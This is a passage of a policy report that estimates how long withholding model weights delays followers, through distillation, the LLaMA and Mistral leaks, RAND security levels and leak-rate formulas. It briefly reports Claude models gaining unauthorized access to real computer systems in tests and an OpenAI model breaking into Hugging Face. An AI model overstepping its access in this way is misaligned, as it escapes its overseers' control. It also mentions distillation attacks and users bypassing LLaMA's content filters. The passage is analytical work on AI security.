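None of this evidence shows how much the copying helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

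### Why a distilled model can still fall behind on hard tasks

Kimi K3 matched leading models on many general tests but did much worse at turning software flaws into attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers the explanation that Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit development. UK AISI and CAISI turned those safeguards off for their tests, so they measured skills that Claude's customers, including any distillers, could rarely have seen.

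If this is right, safeguards on a closed model restrict its own users and also slow followers in the fields that worry people most, including biology, where Anthropic and other companies block many requests.

The Decoder's explanation is plausible, but there are others. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language, a task no safeguard blocks. Hard tasks may require the student model to practice more itself. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a follower has to build its own practice environments and pay for the computing. It also warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks. A fairer test of The Decoder's idea would compare K3's lag on hard tasks that Claude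 refuses with its lag on equally hard tasks that Claude accepts.

Blocked answers did not hold followers back for long. By October, GLM-5.3 was writing working exploits from Firefox's security fixes. Either its developer trained this skill without Claude's help, its developer got it from a less guarded model, or the model's general programming skill carried over.

### Published methods and people who change jobs

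Followers can learn from a closed model's announcement even without using its outputs. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others work out and reproduce the key advances.

The best-documented case is in biology. In late 2020, DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but disclosed only an outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that outline to build RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much computing. The team built it without the full method, which DeepMind published on the day RoseTTAFold appeared.

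Well-funded labs can copy even faster. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic replicated a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

Followers also build on one another's work. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites unnamed sources who say that DeepSeek's open releases give other Chinese laboratories a base model close to the frontier, and that these laboratories close the remaining gap with further training. This claim is consistent with R1's costs, since the base model was by far the most expensive part. It also means that one developer's open releases can shorten the lag for all the others.

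People who change jobs take knowledge with them, but this does not clearly favour followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, and others have moved from universities and smaller companies to the richest laboratories. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Epoch AI doubts that staff movement and copied methods together could make up for having a tenth of the computing power.

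Followers still need to experiment even when they know the method. MiniMax and Z.ai both use more computing for research than for their final training runs. If followers could skip most of the experiments, they should devote a larger share of their computing to final runs than the leaders do. Only MiniMax does, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to settle the question. A follower that needs a new base model must also wait for it to train, which takes three months in Epoch AI's example.

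### A formula for catching up

Suppose a leader used C₁ arithmetic operations to train a model, and the amount needed to reach the same level falls by a factor of g every year. After t years the level needs C₁ / gᵗ operations. A follower that can afford C₂ catches up when the two are equal:

**t = ln(C₁ / C₂) / ln g**

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 11.4. With g set to 3, a common value, the predicted lag is ln 11.4 / ln 3, or about 2.2 years. But Moonshot released K2.5, which scores almost as high on the ECI, less than six months after GPT-5.

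The formula also overestimates R1's lag behind o1. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much computing as R1, which at g = 3 predicts a lag of 2.1 years, but the lag is usually counted as 4.3 months.

One possibility is that 3 is far too low. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the cost of matching an existing level falls much faster than that, and its data for some levels imply a factor of 16 to 26. A commenter on the post considers those figures too high as a measure of pure efficiency, because they also reflect how developers tune models to benchmarks, but agrees that 3 is too low. The prediction for K2.5 is very sensitive to the choice:

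| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Predicted time to match GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27 months |
| 10 | 13 months |
| 16 | 11 months |
| 26 | 9 months |
| 60 | 7 months |
| 170 | 6 months |

Efficiency almost certainly did not improve by a factor of 170 a year, so something else must be wrong with the comparison.

Part of the problem is that C₁ should be the least computing that could have reached the level when GPT-5 came out, rather than the amount OpenAI used. The two can be very different. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times K2.5's total, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower than K2.5. Two weeks before GPT-5's release, Alibaba published a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.8 with only 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Open-weight developers were already training efficiently enough to get within about four points of GPT-5, so they did not have to make up the whole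 elevenfold difference afterwards.

K2.5 also fell 1.8 points short of GPT-5's score, which its successor K2.6 passed after 8.4 months. The implied g falls from 170 to 32 if K2.6 took about as much computing as K2.5, and to 12 if it took twice as much. Allowing for training to public benchmarks would reduce g further. Distillation probably accounts for some of what remains.

The formula is still useful for estimating how a change in computing power would affect the lag. If g is 10 and a new export rule halves the computing power available to a follower, the lag grows by ln 2 / ln 10 years, or 3.6 months. Direct measurements give a much better estimate of the lag itself, and using g = 3 in the formula will overstate it by a year or more.

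### How many months distillation saves

Neither the accusers nor Epoch AI gives a figure in months. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make a follower's computing power go several times further across a broad set of skills, and much further on a narrow set, but it calls the evidence patchy. Part of that evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so a factor of six is the upper limit on its contribution in that case.

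The formula can turn such a factor into months. Let d be the factor by which distillation reduces the computing a follower needs:

**t = ln(C₁ / (d × C₂)) / ln g**

This calculation assumes that the observed lag of about seven months already includes distillation, and it keeps the ratio of 11.4. If d is 2, the follower would have needed about 10 months without distillation, so distillation saved it three months. If d is 3, it would have needed 13 months, so distillation saved it six. If d is 5, it would have needed 21 months, which seems too long given that GPT-4's lag was 13 to 16 months. The calculation has all the problems of C₁, so it gives only a rough idea of the time saved.

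A more direct test began in autumn 2026, when US developers tightened their defences. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed that date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, until the new chip rule threatened to push the release into 2027. The delay before the chip rule was therefore a month or two, and the safeguards explain only part of it. This may understate their effect, because they were new and Z.ai may already have collected much of what it needed.

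A developer that restricts access to a model instead of selling it generally might delay followers by roughly three extra months, provided they have no equally good model to distill from. Three months is a central guess, with a range of one to six.

### Which kinds of restraint slow which route

| What the developer holds back | What becomes harder | What followers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | running the model, building on it, copying its full probabilities | train on its answers |
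| All answers, except to selected users | distillation, grading, generating tasks | use another company's model |
| Reasoning traces | copying long solutions | ask for an explanation afterwards, or use the model as a grader |
| Answers on dangerous topics | copying those particular skills | copy general skills that carry over |
| Papers and technical details | rebuilding the method | infer it from the product, hire staff, or find it independently |

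Withholding weights matters most when training the base model accounts for most of the cost, as it did for R1. The leading companies keep their base models private, so a follower has to train its own or use the best one that another developer has published.

Restricting access to all of a model's answers is the surest way to stop others from distilling it. The attacks by seven Chinese laboratories that Anthropic reported in September targeted its generally available models (Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*). But restricting a model protects only the skills that no other company sells. After OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

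Hiding reasoning traces, as OpenAI did with o1, is a cheaper compromise. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier turns of a conversation in ways that could draw out Claude's reasoning, and it limited the transfer of reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that such measures cut the reasoning tokens distillers could extract by 90 to 99%. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure, and Anthropic concedes that the measures cost it revenue and may disrupt legitimate customers.

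Keeping o1's methods secret did little to slow DeepSeek, which already had its own form of reinforcement learning. Secrecy probably delays followers longer when the method is new and they aren't already working on something similar. It can do little to stop training from getting cheaper, since followers find many of the savings themselves. DeepSeek also publishes its cost-saving methods, so other developers can use them too.

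## Allowing for leaks and theft

Followers need months to distill or rebuild a closed model. If its weights leak, followers can download them, and the delay from withholding ends that day. The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of language models that leaked in March 2023, a week after Meta announced it.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights. Meta would decide each application individually, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

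On 3 March somebody posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of from a central site. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

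Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. The company also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline, but this did not remove the copies people already had. GNET (2023), a research network that studies how extremists use technology, found that customised models and screenshots of their conversations kept appearing in large numbers on 4chan after Meta asked for the download link to be taken down. Some users claimed to have bypassed the features meant to block xenophobic content.

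Three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, and whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through a service instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat. Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

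### What people built from the leaked model

The leaked LaMA could only continue text, because Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Within a month, outsiders had added that training and got the model running on ordinary devices. The dates below come mainly from two accounts written at the time: Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, and an internal memo by a Google researcher, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

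| Date in 2023 | Days after the leak | What outsiders had done |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 8 | run the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token |
| 13 March | 10 | trained Alpaca, a version that follows instructions |
| 14 March | 11 | run LLaMA on an old smartphone at one second per token |
| 18 March | 15 | run it at a practical speed on a laptop without a graphics chip |
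| 30 March | 27 | trained Vicuna, a version for conversation |

These versions did very well in early comparisons graded by GPT-4. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca 76% and Vicuna 92%, against 93% for Google's Bard and 100% for ChatGPT, according to a chart that Willison describes. But Gudibande and colleagues found that such comparisons reward style. The extra training made LLaMA much more useful, but probably did not bring its ability within a few points of ChatGPT's.

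Some of this work would have happened without the leak. The Stanford researchers who made Alpaca were the kind of applicants Meta was approving, so they could have obtained the weights legitimately. They soon took Alpaca's public demo offline (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*), but by then anyone with the leaked weights could use the published code to make something similar. Without the leak, the hobbyists would have had to start from weaker models, but alternatives soon appeared. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras published models it had trained from scratch, and in April the Open Assistant project showed that its data for training chatbots also worked on Pythia-12B, which had no connection with LLaMA.

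### How many months the leak removed

To estimate what the leak changed, we need to know when an equally good model would have become downloadable anyway. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon-40B in late May 2023, a little under three months after the leak. Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July, four and a half months after the leak.

Whether Falcon-40B counts depends on which LLaMA it has to match. When Meta published Llama 2, it reported that Falcon-40B scored about 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 47% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and 63% for the largest one. The largest Llama 2 scored 69%. On these figures, the leak made a model as good as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA available less than three months early, and one as good as the largest LLaMA four and a half months early. MMLU is only one exam, and Meta was testing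 a rival's model, so Falcon-40B may have been closer to the largest LLaMA than these scores indicate.

The leak may also have brought forward the release of Llama 2. The Google memo called Meta the "one clear winner", because outsiders were now improving a model built on Meta's design and Meta could use their work in its own products. If Meta's managers agreed and released Llama 2 sooner as a result, the public would have waited longer for an equal model without the leak, and the leak shortened that wait by more than four and a half months. But Meta already favoured sharing its models and might have published Llama 2 in July regardless.

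The largest LLaMA leaked seven days after it was announced in February. Without the leak, the delay would have been nearly five months, until the release of Llama 2 in July.

The leak did not make any frontier capability downloadable. *LLaMA* (2023) described the largest version as competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, two closed models from spring 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak, and open-weight models took another 13 to 16 months to match it. LLaMA was also far from having the dangerous capabilities that worry governments now, so the harm people did with it is a poor guide to the harm a leak would do today. The speed at which it spread is more informative, because Meta could not have slowed the spread by improving its security after 3 March.

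### Sharing weights with outsiders

Meta sent LLaMA's files to many people it did not employ, and any one of them could pass on a copy. LLaMA's fate therefore says more about gated sharing (giving the weights themselves to approved outsiders) than about a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. If n people hold the weights and each has the same independent chance q of leaking them, then:

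**chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak is about 5% with ten recipients and over 99% with a thousand. Careful vetting lowers each recipient's chance of leaking, but it would have to do so a hundredfold to offset a hundredfold increase in recipients. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to any malicious actor who looked for it.

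A similar leak happened to Mistral in January 2024, with far fewer recipients. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the hosting site Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, as The Decoder reported. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He called it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" to customers (TechBriefly, 2024). The copy was quantised, with each weight stored less precisely so that the model would run on cheaper hardware. It also carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but not recall the copies.

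This leak probably changed less than LLaMA's. In early tests by users, the leaked model matched or slightly beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time. Mistral published the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024. If Mixtral 8x22B was at least as good as the leaked model, the leak brought the capability forward by two to three months at most.

In 2026 outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected partners. No one has reported that they obtained its weights. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg, a small group from a private online channel began using the model the day it was announced, through an Anthropic contractor's access. They reportedly used it for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access extended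 beyond the contractor's environment.

This kind of breach does not change the delay from withholding weights, because nobody can download the model and the developer can cut off the intruders once it finds them. But it makes it less safe to assume that restricted access stops all distillation, since a group that went unnoticed for longer could have collected many of the model's answers.

### Theft by someone who keeps the weights

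A state or company that steals weights usually has good reasons not to post them online. Posting them would end its advantage over everyone else and reveal the theft.

If a thief keeps stolen weights private, the theft ends the delay for the thief but not for the public, so an estimate needs a separate figure for each group of concern. Suppose a developer withholds a model that would otherwise become downloadable after six months, and a foreign intelligence service steals it after one month. The delay is then one month for the intelligence service and still six months for amateurs and small criminal groups. The six-month figure matters most for the risk that a novice makes a pathogen, unless the service passes the weights on, while the one-month figure matters most for the risk that a rival state uses the model for cyberattacks.

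Theft can still bring the public date forward. The thief might lose control of its copy, or a company might build on stolen weights and publish the result as its own open-weight model. Outsiders would see that company as an unusually fast follower. If the theft rate is 20% a year and one in ten stolen models becomes public soon afterwards, theft adds about two percentage points to the yearly rate of public leaks.

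Past cases can't show how often model weights are stolen. A public leak is hard to miss, since thousands of people download the files, but a competent thief leaves no public trace, and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore much better evidence about leaks than about theft.

### RAND's security levels

Because thefts are hard to count, people who study weight security usually ask which attackers a developer could stop. The standard reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways to obtain weights, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and judged how feasible each way was for each class. They then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

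| Security level | Strongest attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The first three levels matter most for estimating the public delay. People who would post weights online, whether to make a point, cause trouble or impress others, are more likely to be amateurs, criminals or insiders than intelligence officers. A developer at level 3 could therefore have a low risk of a public leak and still be vulnerable to theft by a state.

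The levels describe whom a developer could probably stop. They don't give the probability of a leak, which also depends on how many people try to steal the weights. They apply to weights a developer is guarding, so they are little help once it has sent copies to outsiders, as Meta and Mistral did.

Developers do not appear to publish which security level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by Far.ai, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers a personal estimate. The closest thing to a general assessment is in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which adapts the five levels to research know-how. It concludes that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is a guess about the lower levels and gives no assurance about levels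 4 and 5.

Security may also get harder. According to SecurityWeek, Nevo and colleagues doubt that current methods can secure future models that have to interact with the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted to "a failure of operational security" after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet. The incidents didn't involve the theft of weights, but they show that a leading developer can still make basic mistakes in containing its systems.

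Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weight files in a few places, but RAND points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some insights. Losing know-how lets a follower build an equal model sooner, whereas a leak of the weights ends the delay. An estimate should therefore count lost know-how in the lag rather than in the chance of a leak.

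### The correction for leaks

To turn the risk of a leak into months, let L be the delay the developer would get if nothing leaked, after any allowance for other developers. If the weights leak at time T, the actual delay is T or L, whichever is shorter. Suppose a leak is equally likely at every moment, with a constant rate h. The chance that the weights are still private after time t is then e^(−ht), and adding up that chance over the whole period from 0 to L gives the average delay:

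**expected delay = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h**

L and h must use the same unit of time. If the yearly chance of a leak is p, then h = −ln(1 − p) per year. A 10% yearly chance gives h = 0.105, and a 50% chance gives 0.693. If L is six months, or 0.5 years, a 10% yearly chance gives (1 − e^(−0.0527)) / 0.105 = 0.487 years, or 5.8 months.

| Delay without leaks | 10% yearly chance of a leak | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
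| 6 months | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 12 months | 11.4 | 10.8 | 8.7 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 19.4 | 13.0 |
| 48 months | 39.2 | 31.7 | 16.2 |

Even a 50% yearly chance of a leak shortens a six-month delay by less than a month on average, but it removes about two-thirds of a four-year delay. Leaks matter more for long delays because there is more time for one to happen and there are more months to lose when it does. When the risk is low, doubling L therefore roughly quadruples the loss. At a 10% yearly chance, the average loss is 0.15 months over six months, 0.6 over twelve and 2.4 over twenty-four.

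The average delay also can't exceed 1/h, however long the developer intends to withhold the model. At a 50% yearly chance of a leak, that limit is about 17 months. A government that wanted to withhold a capability for four years would have to cut the yearly chance of a leak to about 4% to keep even 92% of that time on average.

The 5.8-month average can mislead anyone planning defences, because it doesn't show how early a leak could come. With a 10% yearly chance of a leak or theft and a six-month lag, the weights stay private for the full six months about 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, they stay private for three months on average, but they could leak in the first week.

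### Choosing a leak rate

The record of public leaks gives a rough value for h. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each kept their leading models' weights private since before LLaMA leaked. That is more than ten company-years, apparently without a public leak of those weights. If each company had a 26% chance of a leak each year, ten company-years would pass without one about 5% of the time. With a 7% chance, that would happen about half the time.

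A 7% yearly chance of a leak or theft shortens a six-month delay by about three days on average, and a 26% chance shortens it by a little under two weeks. For a model that stays on its developer's own servers, 10% seems a sensible central figure. It is somewhat higher than the record suggests because leading models are now more valuable to attackers than they were in 2023, and AI systems have become better at hacking. For a developer that shares its weights with customers or researchers, the LLaMA and Mistral cases justify a much higher figure, perhaps 50% or more.

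### When the rate is not constant

The formula assumes that the risk of a leak stays constant over time. With gated sharing, the risk instead jumps when the developer sends out copies. A 50% chance of a leak within a year means a 29% chance within six months. If every such leak came in the first week, as LLaMA's did, the expected delay would be 4.3 months, compared with 5.1 if the risk were spread evenly.

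The risk also begins before a model's public launch. GPT-4 existed for about seven months before OpenAI released it, and someone could in principle have copied it during that time. Such a leak could make a capability downloadable before defenders knew it existed. An estimate that counts from launch should first reduce the expected delay by the chance that the weights have already leaked. If the yearly chance of a leak is 10%, the chance over seven months of internal use is about 6%.

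After launch, the rate could rise if the developer copies the weights to more data centres or if attackers need months to prepare, and it could fall if security improves or if people lose interest once better models are available. When a developer expects a large change, it can split the period into stages and use a different rate for each.

A single intruder or insider might also take several models at once, because a company tends to store its models in similar ways. Treating the leaks of eight successive models as independent risks gives the right average delay for each model, but understates the chance that several delays are cut short on the same day. That chance matters more than the average to defenders who need most of the delays to last.

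## How much of the delay one developer can secure alone

Leaks shorten a six-month delay only slightly, but other developers can cut it to a few weeks. The open-weight lag of six to eight months exists because every company ahead of the open-weight developers keeps its best weights private. If one of them published its best weights, the others would gain no further delay by withholding theirs.

### The rule for one developer's share

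Suppose three developers reach capability c at times t₁ < t₂ < t₃, and each would publish its weights on reaching c. Then:

**delay from restraint by the first developer = t₂ − t₁**

**delay from restraint by the first two developers = t₃ − t₁**

If the dates are January, March and August, the outcomes are:

| Who withholds | When c becomes downloadable | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | January | none |
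| only the first developer | March | 2 months |
| only the second developer | January | none |
| the first two | August | 7 months |

The first developer can secure two months of delay on its own, and the second can secure none. If both withhold their weights, the delay is seven months, so five of those months depend on both of them.

Some developers would withhold their weights whatever the others did, usually for commercial reasons. The rule excludes them, so t₂ is the date when the next developer reaches c and publishes it.

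### A leader with closed rivals

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a record ECI of 153.45. Three other developers of closed models passed that score within five months, according to Epoch AI's table. The first open-weight model to match it was probably GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated equal to GPT-5.2.

| Developer | First model at this level | Date | Delay if it had published | Months it preserved by withholding |
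|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | none | 7.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 0.8 months | 6.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 2.6 months | 4.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 4.6 months | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | mid-June 2026 | 7.0 months | – |

Google preserved the whole seven-month delay by withholding its weights, but only because three rivals also withheld theirs. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-5.2, Google's withholding would have preserved 23 days of that delay.

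Given what the others did, each closed developer could fairly claim credit for the months of delay in the last column. Those claims add up to 20 months, but the public waited only seven. Adding up the delays that individual companies claim therefore counts the same months several times.

An estimate made in advance also has to allow for rivals that might publish. Suppose that in November 2025 a forecaster had given OpenAI a 10% chance of publishing its first model at this level, Anthropic 5% and Meta 50%, all independent of one another. The expected delay would have been:

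**0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 2.6 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 4.6 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 7.0 ≈ 5.2 months**

The probabilities are invented, but 50% would have been reasonable for Meta, which had already published many leading models. Meta accounts for more than half of the 1.8 months lost, even though it reached this level last.

### A leader with open-weight rivals

A company whose closest rivals publish their weights can secure much less. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it became the best open-weight model on the ECI, with 151.60. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released 13 days earlier, scored 149.94. The frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. If Z.ai improved at the lower rate, it would have drawn level after:

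**(151.60 − 149.94) / 14 × 12 ≈ 1.4 months**

At 15 points a year, Moonshot's lead equals 1.3 months of progress. This estimate is rough because the two scores' confidence intervals mostly overlap, so Moonshot may have had no lead.

The releases that followed K2.6 give a second estimate of the delay Moonshot could have secured by withholding it. DeepSeek published V4 Pro within days. If V4 Pro was as capable as K2.6, withholding K2.6 would have delayed open weights at this capability level by less than a week. If it was not, the delay would have lasted about eight weeks, until GLM-5.2 came out. Moonshot could therefore have lengthened the open-weight lag at this level from five months to seven at most.

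Kimi K3 attracted far more attention. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. But Moonshot had little more control over when comparable capabilities became openly available. It published K3's weights in late July, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. By October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities. For any cyberattack that GLM-5.3 could carry out as well as K3, withholding K3's weights would have delayed open access to that capability by five weeks at most.

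### Which developers still publish

To apply the rule, an estimator needs to know who will publish next, and several companies have changed their policies since 2025.

OpenAI publishes the weights of models that are well behind its best. It released gpt-oss-120b, which has an ECI of 140.8, two days before GPT-5, which scores 150.0. The frontier usually takes nearly eight months to advance that far. Alibaba had already published the weights of a model that scored 145.8, so gpt-oss did not make any general capability openly available sooner. Google also publishes the weights of its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

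Meta has been less predictable. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4 rather than to concern about misuse. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, well above any open-weight model at the time. If Meta had released the weights, an open-weight model would have reached that level about three and a half months before K3, which was probably the first to do so.

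In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a home computer, and promised to release the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2. A few weeks later it released Muse Spark 1.3 but would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Alibaba has also alternated between releasing and withholding its best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reports that by April 2026 the company was keeping its best model private, apparently for business reasons. The newsletter calls this a first for Alibaba, though Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through a service. The April decision produced no measurable delay, because Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, appeared on the same day as K2.6, which scored higher and was free to download.

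By August, Business Standard counted Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but did not release the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It promised to release smaller open versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

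DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of their leading models in 2026. Mistral published some of the best open-weight models of 2024 and still releases weights. But its Shieldstral, from summer 2026, is a small model for screening text and images, so it does not affect the frontier.

A developer can also publish a model after removing the dangerous capability. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under the rule, such a release ends the delay only if the model still has capability c or if users can cheaply restore it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told them that leaving offensive cyber material out of training is a good compromise but "not perfect".

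### How restraint changes what rivals do

The rule takes t₂ as given, but one company's restraint can affect when its rivals reach c and whether they publish.

Rivals save work by building on released weights, and R1's costs suggest that they can save a lot. Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest Japanese model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither Rakuten AI 3.0 nor Sea-Lion is a leading open-weight model, so they don't show how much time a close rival would save.

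If rivals need s extra months without the leader's weights, the delay grows from t₂ − t₁ to t₂ + s − t₁. Whether to add s depends on whether rivals had those weights before t₂. Z.ai built GLM-5.2 without access to Gemini 3 Pro's weights, so GLM-5.2's date already reflects Google's decision to withhold them. Moonshot did publish K2.6's weights, so s may need to be added in that case. DeepSeek can't have built V4 Pro on K2.6 in a few days, but Z.ai had eight weeks to study K2.6 before it released GLM-5.2, and might have needed longer without it. The effect would be greater if Moonshot withheld all its models, not just one.

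A company that withholds may also lose users to rivals. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's closed release worried developers who had built projects on Llama. After an OpenAI model broke into the hosting site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face defended itself with the open model GLM-5.2 because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that restricting open models would give Chinese developers an advantage, according to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*.

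More users could give a rival more money and feedback, and so bring t₂ forward. These cases show why users might switch, but none shows a rival reaching a capability sooner as a result. It is even less clear whether researchers change jobs over release policy, and the large pay differences between companies probably matter more to them.

The events of spring 2026 offer little evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai went on publishing after Alibaba had kept its best model private, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in the same month that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. If other developers did follow, the delay could be longer than the rule suggests.

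By November more Chinese companies were limiting what they released. Alibaba had withheld Qwen4-Max, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their models' offensive skills, and Z.ai had postponed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing. US companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months, and their example may have influenced the Chinese companies. But Ding and Anderson link the changes to a series of signals from the Chinese government, including a proposed export ban in October. Z.ai acted before that proposal, but it had already attended official talks in July on limiting foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Because both influences were present, nobody can say how much of the change was imitation of US companies.

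### When governments make restraint joint

A law or an agreement can make several developers hold back at once, which moves the date from t₂ to t₃ or later. China's decisions matter most because Chinese laboratories supply nearly all up-to-date open-weight language models, according to Transpacifica.

The ECI scores give a rough estimate of how much a complete halt to Chinese open-weight releases would have delayed public access in spring 2026. If the best remaining open-weight model had been at the level of gpt-oss-120b, 10.8 points below K2.6, the public would have been about nine months further behind. That figure assumes that no American or European company would have released the weights of a better model in response, but Meta could have eliminated the nine-month delay by releasing those of Muse Spark.

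China has not ordered such a halt. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and also called for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

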